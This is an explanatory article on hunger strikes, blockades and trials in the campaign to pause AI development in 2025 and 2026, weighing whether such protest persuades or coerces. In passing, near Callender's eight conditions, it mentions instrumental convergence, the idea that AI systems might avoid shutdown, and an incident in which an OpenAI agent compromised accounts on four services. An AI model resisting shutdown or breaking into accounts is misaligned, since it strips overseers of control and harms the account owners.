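# Hunger strikes and moral-pressure protest in the campaign to pause AI

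## What hunger strikes are and why AI protesters turned to them

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, put a folding chair near an entrance to the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable AI systems, and stopped eating. He set up a chalkboard beside the chair that read "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). He fasted for 30 days. Within the first week, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own fast outside Google DeepMind in London. In November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic and had reached the tenth day when Pho (2026) reported on it in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

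In a hunger strike, a person publicly refuses food in support of a demand or protest, usually while still taking water and electrolytes, the salts that keep the heart and muscles working. Reichstadter's fast has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, yet a passerby might take the danger more seriously because of it, or might just feel guilty. This raises the question of whether such a protest respects the judgment of the people it addresses or forces them through guilt.

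Hunger strikes are mainly a prisoners' tactic. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), a set of ethical rules for doctors, describes them as usually a protest by people "who lack other ways of making their demands known". Shah's *Refusal to Eat* follows the practice through the twentieth century among suffragists, Irish republicans, interned Japanese Americans and opponents of apartheid. Reichstadter, by contrast, could vote, lobby, write and go home whenever he liked, so something else must explain why he and the other AI protesters thought they had exhausted the ordinary ways of making a demand.

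### What the campaigners fear and ask for

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models. The campaigners object to a race among them towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most cognitive tasks, and then towards superintelligence, which would surpass them. One fear is that a very powerful system whose goals differ from human values would pursue those goals at people's expense. Another is that someone will use such a system to start a war or spread a disease. Reichstadter worries mostly about the first. He told Morgan that AI systems could become powerful enough "to control the world" and would not need to be conscious to do it.

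He did not have to go far to find experts who agreed. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. A couple of months later the heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI themselves put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. That second statement matters a great deal to the strikers. Reichstadter complained to reporters for The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* that Anthropic was building something its own chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged could endanger his life and his children's. So he was asking Amodei to act on a premise Amodei had already signed. (The signature doesn't settle the matter. Someone can believe the risk is real and still think it better for a cautious company to be at the front than a careless one.)

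The campaigners want an AI pause, meaning a halt, by agreement or law, to the development of more powerful AI systems. Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to spend its resources on ending the global race through international negotiation. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt if the other companies halted too. Both men's demands extended beyond a single company because only an agreement among companies or a law can stop everyone's work. If one company stopped alone, another might simply take the lead.

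Callender's strike had a narrower target, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train more capable successors. The worry is that once AI builds the next AI, people may have little time to notice a problem and less to correct it. Davis (2026) quotes the demand as "stop doing RSI" in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. Callender also wanted Anthropic to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

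Two organisations, PauseAI and Stop AI, are behind much of this protest. PauseAI holds that nobody should build superintelligence until it can be done safely, and it forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and favours civil disobedience. Reichstadter helped found Stop AI with Sam Kirchner, whom he had met through PauseAI, but left after internal disputes before beginning his hunger strike outside Anthropic.

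### From the inside game to the pavement

For most of its history, the movement to make AI safe avoided street protest. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game", in which worried people took jobs in AI companies, government or think tanks and argued for caution from there. This approach got results in both companies and government. Advocates inside the companies won computing power for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up an institute that recruited technical staff from leading companies to test models, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had pushed for.

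Much of this was easy to undo. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its own act. In August 2025, technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder backed a new network of political funds, which launched with more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. Some campaigners also suspected that safety researchers inside the companies were lending respectability to the race they had hoped to slow.

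Samuel Shadrach, who also went on hunger strike in 2025, put the disappointment more bluntly. Shadrach returned to discussions of AI risk after two years and found the same people giving the same speeches with money from the same funders, while AI had advanced enormously. Shadrach felt that nothing had changed. That view is unfair, since the laws and institutes were real, but the safeguards had advanced much less than the technology, and some had gone backwards. Seeing so little change left Shadrach with an almost overwhelming sense of personal responsibility, which helps to explain why the next step was a fast rather than another policy paper.

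Trazzi reached the same conclusion after attending a small, short PauseAI demonstration that he thought was easy to ignore. He told Transformer that a one-day event does not pressure a company, but "coming every day" and "actually being annoying" do. A hunger strike almost inherently does this, because the day count on the board goes up each morning whether or not anybody inside responds.

These setbacks don't fully explain why the AI strikers protested outside companies, since governments were mostly responsible for them. Hunger strikers in the climate movement had also usually targeted governments, as Transformer points out. One online commenter, considering why Anthropic in particular might be a good target, observed that many of its employees care about safety, so a hunger striker outside would start arguments within the company that he would not start at a more reckless firm. Amodei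 had also spoken often about the dangers of AI and would look inconsistent if the company treated the striker badly. These tactics are sensible, but they put pressure first on people who already share some of the striker's fears.

Only part of the movement has taken up street protest. In March 2026 Trazzi and Reichstadter joined a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which Trazzi, according to Futurism, called the biggest AI safety protest in US history so far. But Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue tend not to like protesting, and as late as December 2026 Pho saw a gap between how urgent the movement says the danger is and how willing its members are to do anything drastic. The writer Anton Leicht opposed building a mass movement at all because he thought crude slogans would come to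 dominate it and muddy the policy debate.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and moral blackmail

Moral pressure is an attempt to influence someone through guilt, shame, pity or the example of sacrifice, rather than argument alone. The term does not imply that the attempt is fair or unfair. Four narrower terms help in judging fairness, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a woman wants her brother to share the care of their elderly father.

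She might try persuasion by showing him the calendar, which has her own name on every weekend since spring. She would be giving him reasons, and if he agreed, it would be because he found them good.

She might instead tell him, falsely, that their father weeps after every visit he misses. That is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or distorts a person's judgment without force or threat. Philosophers have not settled on an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Whether a hunger strike counts as manipulation depends on the definition. A man sitting next to a chalkboard that states his demand is not manipulating anybody if manipulation has to be hidden. But he may be if pressure is enough, because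 nagging and guilt trips are standard examples of manipulation and neither is hidden.

According to the same survey, though, making someone feel guilty about what they plan to do may not count as manipulation at all if the plan is seriously immoral, because the guilt would be deserved. This can't settle the case of Anthropic, since the company and the strikers disagree about whether its work is seriously wrong.

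Now suppose the sister owns the flat her brother rents and says she will evict him unless he takes every second weekend. This is coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Kiener, in *Coercion*, explains that "worse off" is difficult to apply because it needs a point of comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to be treated. The two comparisons also give different results for a hunger strike, though the case is milder. Companies do not normally have someone starving at the entrance, so a fast that will continue until the company yields makes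 it worse off than usual. It is much less clear that the company is worse off than it has a right to be, since nobody has a right to a pavement free of critics.

Kiener adds that most theorists use "coerce" only when the target gives in. Anthropic did not give in to Reichstadter, so on that usage his strike was at most attempted coercion. Theorists also dispute whether moral pressure alone can coerce, for instance when a person sees no acceptable alternative to giving a kidney to a dying spouse.

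Finally, the sister might fly abroad for a fortnight without arranging care, and text her brother from the airport. He can still refuse, but only by leaving their father alone. *Moral Blackmail and the Family* (Keller, 2016) defines moral blackmail as a wrongful strategy of this kind, in which one person manipulates another's circumstances so that every option except the desired one becomes morally wrong. *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail* (Keller, 2018) describes the same structure in jobs that oblige people to look after someone else's interests. An example would be a nurse whose manager has found no replacement for the night shift.

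The term does not fit hunger strikes exactly. The brother really would wrong his father by staying at home, but it is far from obvious that Anthropic would wrong Reichstadter by carrying on, since he could eat at any time. The usual charge is therefore looser, that the striker sets things up so that the target will seem, or feel, responsible for a harm if it refuses the demand.

### Civil disobedience as an analogy

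Much of the philosophy of protest concerns civil disobedience, which John Rawls defines as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy (*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*). Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's front door fit that definition reasonably well. The protest at Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026, on the day the company's shares began trading, might fit it too. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police made arrests there.

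Fasting on a public pavement is usually legal, so it is not civil disobedience in this sense, but the arguments about civil disobedience still largely apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, lawful protest shares most of the features of the unlawful kind, including the conscientious motive and the wish to bring about lasting change through moral dialogue. Going hungry also shows that a striker is sincere, as accepting arrest does for people who break the law.

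The analogy fails in places, though. A lawful faster has no breach of the law to justify, so the main thing to judge is what the fast does to other people and to the faster. Rawls also had in mind an appeal to the majority of a community about its laws, whereas Reichstadter used his chalkboard to address a private company. Fasting may also conflict with the requirement of nonviolence, since some scholars count self-starvation as violence against oneself. Gandhi, who fasted many times, thought hunger strikes were coercive but believed that other fasts could persuade.

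### Who the strikers address

The company's executives are the most obvious audience. On the first day, Reichstadter gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and said he would keep fasting until Amodei agreed. But he also appealed to the staff. On a video call with Denys Sheremet, who was fasting in London, he retold the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people, and wondered aloud whether Anthropic had "10 people of integrity". In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi likewise calls on managers, directors and employees. An employee can resign or object at a meeting without waiting for the chief executive to change course.

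Strikers also reach passersby. In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter said that he had talked to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many agreed at once that AI would end up killing everyone. Strikers reach many more people through the press, which can also put pressure on a company. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying that it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if the fast had to last more than 40 days. The last audience is government, which may matter most because only governments can make a treaty or a binding law. Trazzi has said he wants people to tell their elected representatives that something is happening.

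A commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), thought a hunger strike could have two purposes. It could draw public attention as a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to endure it, or it could coerce someone into acting. The commenter ruled out coercion in this case and doubted that the strike would work as a signal. The distinction is still useful because the same fast can affect people differently. A passer-by can take it as evidence that a man is frightened enough to stop eating and then walk on, while Amodei faces growing pressure until he acts.

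There are three main views of hunger strikes. The first is that a hunger strike is an appeal to conscience, in which the striker accepts suffering so that others will reconsider what they are doing, but leaves the decision to them. The second is that it is moral blackmail, because the striker creates a harm and then makes the target seem to blame for it. The third is that hunger strikes can be coercive, but people may have a right to them anyway. *The Right to Hunger Strike* (Delmas, 2024) develops this third view for prisoners.

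## The hunger strikes of 2025 and 2026

Which of these views fits a fast depends a good deal on its terms. A striker who promises to stop after three weeks puts less pressure on a company than one who will stop only when the company gives way, and a company can grant a meeting much more easily than it can close a research programme. At least six people have fasted to protest against AI development since September 2025, one of them twice, and they set very different terms.

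### Reichstadter at Anthropic

Reichstadter ate dinner on 31 August 2025 and after that, according to The SF Standard, took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. His first day without food was therefore 1 September, which matches his chalkboard.

Two reports give day counts that are one day behind a 1 September start. SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* counted 9 September as the eighth day, and *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) placed an interview on the ninth day beside a photograph from 10 September. Zhou also dates the letter to Amodei to 2 September, while The SF Standard reports that Reichstadter delivered it on the first day. Because 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday, he may have started his strike outside a nearly empty office and delivered the letter when people returned on Tuesday, and some reporters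 may have counted from then. Counted from 1 September, the thirty-day fast ran to the end of the month.

He was 45, according to the reporters who mention his age. He had run a jewellery business in Florida and, according to Zhou, put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about AI. Zhou writes that he moved to San Francisco in 2022, but Morgan gives the year as 2024. The later date is likelier because he moved after meeting Kirchner through PauseAI, which began in 2023. He had already fasted for two weeks in April 2022, outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to press her to declare a climate emergency.

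In his letter, Reichstadter asked Amodei to either stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to end the global race, or meet him "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger. He gave Wilkins a shorter version in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*: "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation." In his public statement, he also called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to repair the harm they had already done and make sure the public knew how much danger it faced from the race. He told Zhou that the superpowers would have to agree to prohibit advanced AI, and that nobody knew how long that would take.

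Reichstadter wanted Anthropic shut down, but he tied the fast itself only to a meeting with Amodei. The SF Standard reported that he would continue until Amodei agreed to see him, while Wilkins reported that he would continue until Amodei acknowledged him. Amodei could probably have ended the strike by meeting him for an hour, without conceding anything.

He named no maximum number of days. He told The SF Standard that he was there to get the word out "as long as I can", which leaves it unclear whether he would have risked dying. By the second Tuesday he was hunched on the seat of a wheeled walker, drinking water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. Around then he told Wilkins he was "holding up okay". Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, kept him company on 12 September and said she might start a fast too, though there is no record that she did.

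Reichstadter stopped after 30 days without meeting Amodei. In his closing message, which Morgan quotes, he criticized "corrupt and inept governments" for protecting the companies.

### Trazzi and Sheremet at Google DeepMind

Trazzi had started his fast in London by 6 September, when his statement appeared in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*. He was 29 and had done safety research at Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that he was there to support Reichstadter, but Reichstadter told Wilkins that they had not coordinated the two protests. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. The SF Standard spoke to Sheremet on 13 September and reported that he had started fasting six days earlier, so he probably began a day or two after Trazzi.

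Both men asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier AI models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Trazzi described the demand slightly differently in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay that Business Insider put together from a conversation on the fourth day of his strike. There he asked Hassabis to commit not to release another frontier model if the other leading companies agreed to the same.

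The difference between development and release matters because a company could reach the point Trazzi feared without releasing anything. He said in the same essay that he did not think current models could directly cause a catastrophe. He expected the real danger to come with recursive self-improvement, which he thought more likely than not to happen before 2030. If Hassabis had agreed only to stop releases, DeepMind could have continued the work that frightened Trazzi most. The written statement is the better guide to the demand, since Sheremet used the same wording in his own statement and Business Insider edited the essay for length and clarity.

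Both men asked DeepMind to promise to stop if the other companies did too. One critic replied online that this condition made the demand nearly useless, because the other companies would never all agree unless the US government made them. The critic thought Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone. Another commenter thought the demand was clever because DeepMind could agree and lose almost nothing, while the campaign for a pause would gain a lot of publicity. Both can be right, since the promise would not have stopped any work on its own but would have put the head of a frontier AI company on record as willing to stop.

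Trazzi's fast lasted about a week. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter told The SF Standard the next day that Trazzi had suspended his strike, but Trazzi's own words were "My hunger strike ends now". Sheremet carried on, having announced at the outset that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. There is no clear record of when or why he stopped. Davis writes that the London strike was already over when Reichstadter ended his, which would fit Sheremet's three-week maximum.

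### Two fasts directed at governments

Samuel Shadrach fasted on a livestream in India, calling for a treaty between the United States and China to pause further AI research. Shadrach directed this demand at governments rather than at AI company heads such as Amodei and Hassabis, who could not sign a treaty. Shadrach planned to take water and electrolytes but no food for at least 18 days.

Shadrach ruled out fasting to death, but might consider it if there were a more than 50% chance that superintelligence was less than a year away. Shadrach said that things had not got that far. Shadrach fasted at a distance from the AI companies, but was open to fasting outside one of their offices if somebody could solve the visa and funding problems, and estimated the cost at $20,000.

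A reader asked why anyone in power would change course after hearing from the start that the striker would survive, since hunger strikers traditionally put pressure on people who do not want to watch them die or be blamed for their deaths. Shadrach answered that the promise ruled out death but not harm, and that the fast was aimed at the wider public more than the staff of AI companies. Shadrach also said openly that the fast was meant to attract attention, including more subscribers to a YouTube channel about AI risk. Shadrach had promised to fast for eighteen days. No record has turned up of the day the fast ended or of any reply from either government.

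Reichstadter went on hunger strike again in September 2026, at San Francisco City Hall, where Stop AI had held a vigil at the end of 2025. The location fits his parting complaint the year before that governments were sheltering the companies. There seems to be no available account of the exact dates, his precise demand or any official's response, so this strike can add little to a comparison with the others.

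### Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender sat down outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, a few days after the company's shares began trading. News reports differ on how long he had been there. On 27 November, Davis reported that he was entering his fifth day, while Ferreira and TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that he was on his third. A day later, InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) also said he was on his third.

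Callender labelled his post of 26 November "Day 4", which makes 23 November the first day. Pho has the same count, with a photograph of a "day 8" sign on 30 November and a tenth day on 2 December. The lower figure probably comes from an update that Callender gave on his third day, which some outlets reported late.

In that photograph he holds another sign, which asks Anthropic to stop doing "really stupid idea", a joke on the initials of recursive self-improvement. The joke stands in front of an unusually exact list. TechSpot reports eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast:

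1. Anthropic puts a warning on every one of its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue towards lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the United States.
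5. Callender decides that he could use his time better elsewhere, for instance on ways to improve human cognition.
6. Someone comes up with a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. Callender's health deteriorates past thresholds that he has set for himself.

Anthropic had to meet only one of these demands, although Davis's account suggests it had to meet several. The least demanding by far was the warning. Callender wanted it to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals. It would also have to say how long researchers have been discussing the risk of human extinction, and point users to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.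 According to InternetUA, about 250 million people would see the warning.

A company would be reluctant to print such a warning. But TechSpot points out that Anthropic had already warned of the possibility in the prospectus for its share sale, so Callender was to some extent asking it to tell its customers what it had told its investors. Printing the warning would not have stopped any research.

Oddly, none of the eight conditions matches the slogan. If Anthropic gave up recursive self-improvement tomorrow and kept training ordinary models, then on a strict reading Callender would have to go on fasting, because the second condition requires an end to all AI research and most of the company's money as well. (In practice he could presumably go home under the fifth.)

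The last four conditions don't require Anthropic or any government to agree to anything. Reichstadter had announced only one way for his fast to end, and it depended on Amodei. Callender could stop without breaking his terms if he was ill, if he found something better to do, or if somebody made progress in the theory of agents. The eighth condition also limits the fast, though by the state of his body rather than by a date.

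Reports conflict on how long Callender meant to fast. TechSpot reports that he said he could go without food for 40 days or more, while InternetUA reports that he did not want to go beyond 40 days because he wished to spare the company bad publicity. InternetUA's account looks like a garbled version of his remark in Ferreira's article that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go that long to pressure it. Ferreira's direct quotation is more reliable, since InternetUA took the story from other outlets. Reports also conflict on what he planned to do next. TechSpot says that he would take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic put up the warning, and InternetUA says that he would do so if Anthropic refused. TechSpot's version fits the list better, since the warning would end the fast at Anthropic but leave him free to continue the campaign elsewhere.

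Others joined Callender for shorter periods. He wrote that a second person had joined on the second day, and TechSpot identifies a second protester, Sky Parker, who planned a four-day fast that would have ended around 27 November. On Thanksgiving, 26 November, several more people sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates. He also urged people in California to phone their governor, Gavin Newsom, and ask for lawmakers to meet in a special session about RSI, although such a session was not among his conditions.

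He was still fasting on 2 December, the date of the latest report.

### Why Anthropic

Three of these fasts took place outside Anthropic, which talks about the dangers of AI more than most of its rivals do. Former OpenAI executives founded the company in 2021, and it says it has emphasised safety research alongside its products. Wilkins remarks that Anthropic might seem an odd choice for a protest against AGI, given that Amodei has called "AGI" a marketing term.

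The warnings were a large part of Reichstadter's reason for fasting. He argued to Wilkins that the people in charge had not expanded as if the prospect of AGI really alarmed them. Anthropic had just raised some $13 billion, and its co-founder Benjamin Mann had predicted that AGI might arrive as early as 2027 or 2028. Reichstadter also told Zhou that the company was failing in its duty to ensure society understood the risk. Amodei's own warnings also help make sense of the letter, since Reichstadter would have had little reason to fast for an explanation from a chief executive who thought AI was harmless.

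Other reasons were more tactical. The online commenter who thought Anthropic's safety-minded staff made it a good target also pointed out that Stop AI had already protested at OpenAI, where its members had got into trouble for chaining themselves to the building, so a striker there would probably not have lasted as long. The commenter thought employees had influenced Anthropic before, over SB 1047, a 2024 Californian AI safety bill, when the main pressures on the company came from them and from Amazon, one of its big investors. The commenter also thought Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to grant a meeting, and that a strike at one company might set off strikes at others. Trazzi proved the last prediction right within days, but the prediction about a meeting has been much less accurate.

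By the time Callender arrived, Anthropic had made more public statements that campaigners could cite. TechSpot reports that in June 2026 the company said its AI model Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. It also conceded that people might find it harder to stay in control once a model could build the next one. Then, according to Davis, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI. Few companies, if any, had said more about RSI publicly, which made Anthropic a natural target for a protest against it. Callender had also demonstrated against OpenAI in the months before his fast.

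Some people who share the protesters' fears think the protesters are too soft on Anthropic. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) criticized the rally outside the company on the day its shares began trading, where one sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Tadepalli thought such signs treated Anthropic as an ally who needed a scolding, when the protesters should have said plainly that they wanted to stop it, and that the rally would look to a reporter like "a family squabble". The same complaint applies to Reichstadter's fast. He called the company reckless, but also hoped to find people of integrity inside and a chief executive who would come down and talk.

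### How the companies responded

There is no record that Amodei met Reichstadter. About two weeks into the fast, The SF Standard reported that Anthropic had not publicly responded. Morgan wrote in February 2026 that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded to the strikes. When Davis asked Anthropic about Callender, the company did not immediately reply. No report up to 2 December mentions a meeting or a concession.

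Some employees seem to have been friendlier. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, the post introducing the 22-minute documentary he later released, Trazzi says that the protest had internal support from employees at DeepMind. While still fasting, he also wrote that people who worked for Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had encouraged him on the street. InternetUA reports Callender's claim that he had talked to several Anthropic employees, as well as people he took to be connected with the investment firm a16z, and found them sympathetic. All of these accounts come from the strikers themselves. It is also easy to encourage a hunger striker on the way in to work, and doing so doesn't commit an employee to raising the matter with management.

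Four months later, Hassabis said something close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he answered (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). This falls a little short of the demand, because he could advocate a pause without committing his company to one. It is also doubtful that the strike influenced his answer, since he went on to say that he was already on record about wanting the companies to collaborate scientifically as AGI approached.

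Hassabis went further in July 2026. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and that the companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. Somebody would first have to find a major risk, whereas under Trazzi's proposal the other companies' agreement would have been enough to trigger a halt. Again, there is no sign that Hassabis was responding to the strikers.

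### The strikes compared

| Striker and place | Dates | What they took | Demand | Who had to act | Stated limit | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guido Reichstadter, Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September 2025 to about 30 September (30 days) | Water, vitamins, electrolytes | Stop developing advanced AI and help end the race, or explain face to face | Dario Amodei; also Anthropic's managers, directors and staff | No number of days; until Amodei agreed to meet | No public reply or meeting on record |
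| Michaël Trazzi, Google DeepMind, London | By 6 September 2025 to 11 September | No food; drinks and supplements not recorded | Say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all other major companies agreed | Demis Hassabis | None found | None from the company, according to Morgan; Trazzi reports support from employees |
| Denys Sheremet, Google DeepMind, London | About 7 September 2025; over before Reichstadter's fast ended | No food; drinks and supplements not recorded | Same as Trazzi | Demis Hassabis | One to three weeks | None from the company, according to Morgan |
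| Samuel Shadrach, livestream from India | 2025; exact dates not found | Water, electrolytes | US-China treaty to pause further AI research | The two governments | At least 18 days; not to death | None found |
| Guido Reichstadter, San Francisco City Hall | September 2026; exact dates not found | Not found | Precise wording not found | Not found | Not found | None found |
| Elliot Callender, Anthropic, San Francisco | From 23 November 2026; still fasting on 2 December (day 10) | No food; drinks and supplements not recorded | "Stop doing RSI"; any one of eight conditions ends the fast | Anthropic, California, the federal government or the parties to a treaty | His own health thresholds; said he could go 40 days or more | No immediate reply to Davis; no meeting on record |
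| Sky Parker, Anthropic, San Francisco | From about 24 November 2026 | No food; drinks and supplements not recorded | In support of Callender | As for Callender | Four days | None found |

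## Blockades, arrests and staged scenes

While some campaigners fast, others have locked doors, occupied offices and dressed up as rogue software. Unlike a hunger strike, locking a door can delay the work itself until the police cut the chain. Protesters who let the police arrest them rely, as hunger strikers do, on a visible sacrifice. Wearing a costume takes little sacrifice, but it gives photographers a way to show an abstract fear.

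### Why PauseAI and Stop AI parted

Stop AI grew in 2024 out of a dispute over civil disobedience. Kirchner and Reichstadter had pressed for it while they were involved in PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma had founded in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Elmore, quoted in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the dispute ended when she "kicked them out."

Elmore calls PauseAI's own work, such as demonstrating on Capitol Hill and meeting members of Congress, "democratic change through democratic means". PauseAI also has a practical reason to stay within the law, since it wants politicians to meet with it. It vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid being associated with extreme views.

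The groups' aims also divided them. In a press release, Stop AI (2025) defended its call for a permanent ban by arguing that no experiment could ever show that a system smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever. It also demanded the closure of OpenAI, so it had little reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### A chain on OpenAI's door

Reichstadter has said the group blocked OpenAI's doors from October 2024 to February 2025. The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025, and KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* describes how it began. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors and "put our bodies on the line" to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. He invited anyone who agreed to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop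 an imminent threat to people's lives, then ran a steel chain through the front door handles and locked it. He and several others sat down in front of the door.

OpenAI called 911. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

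The protesters chained the front door on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Kirchner had talked about preventing OpenAI from building its system, but the chain can't have delayed anyone's research by much. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the police asked the group to let employees in, so perhaps a few people were working that day. Even so, most of the pressure on OpenAI must have come from the publicity and the arrests. The same chain on a workday morning would have been much closer to coercion, because it would have kept hundreds of people outside and given the company a reason to bargain.

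### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. None of the three denied blocking the door. They wanted a trial to publicise their cause, and Stop AI said it would be the first time "a jury of normal people" had considered whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. This made national headlines, but Altman's lawyers fought the order to testify and the court quashed it in December.

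Only Kaufmyn faced a jury. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 4 December, apparently in breach of an order to stay away, and the police took him to the county jail. There is no clear record of what became of the charges against him.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). Kaufmyn had already made the moral version of this argument at a press conference. She said she and the others believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anybody else would do if they believed that.

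The defence also has to show that the crime could prevent the harm. A juror could accept everything Kaufmyn said about the danger and still doubt that padlocking a closed office reduced it. The police had also offered her a lawful place to protest a few feet away.

It is unclear whether the judge, Michael Begert, allowed the necessity defence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology, testified as an expert witness, so the jury probably heard something about the risks. ynet reports that the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that they considered the argument in some form. But Begert may not have told them they could acquit on that ground, and Russell's evidence might have had a narrower use, such as showing that Kaufmyn's beliefs were sincere.

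In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. Some later reports, including Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, still list that charge. They may have relied on the district attorney's announcement, which predates the sentencing.

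Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, but she expected to serve seven because each day inside counted as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August.

The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned the imprisonment on behalf of a human rights organisation and called for the protection of free expression. Both statements make the case sound larger than it was. Neither account of the blockade mentions anyone in danger, and Kaufmyn could have kept saying the same things from the pavement without being tried for it.

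International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already been in the same jail in December, so it is safer to call her the first person known to have served a sentence for such a protest.

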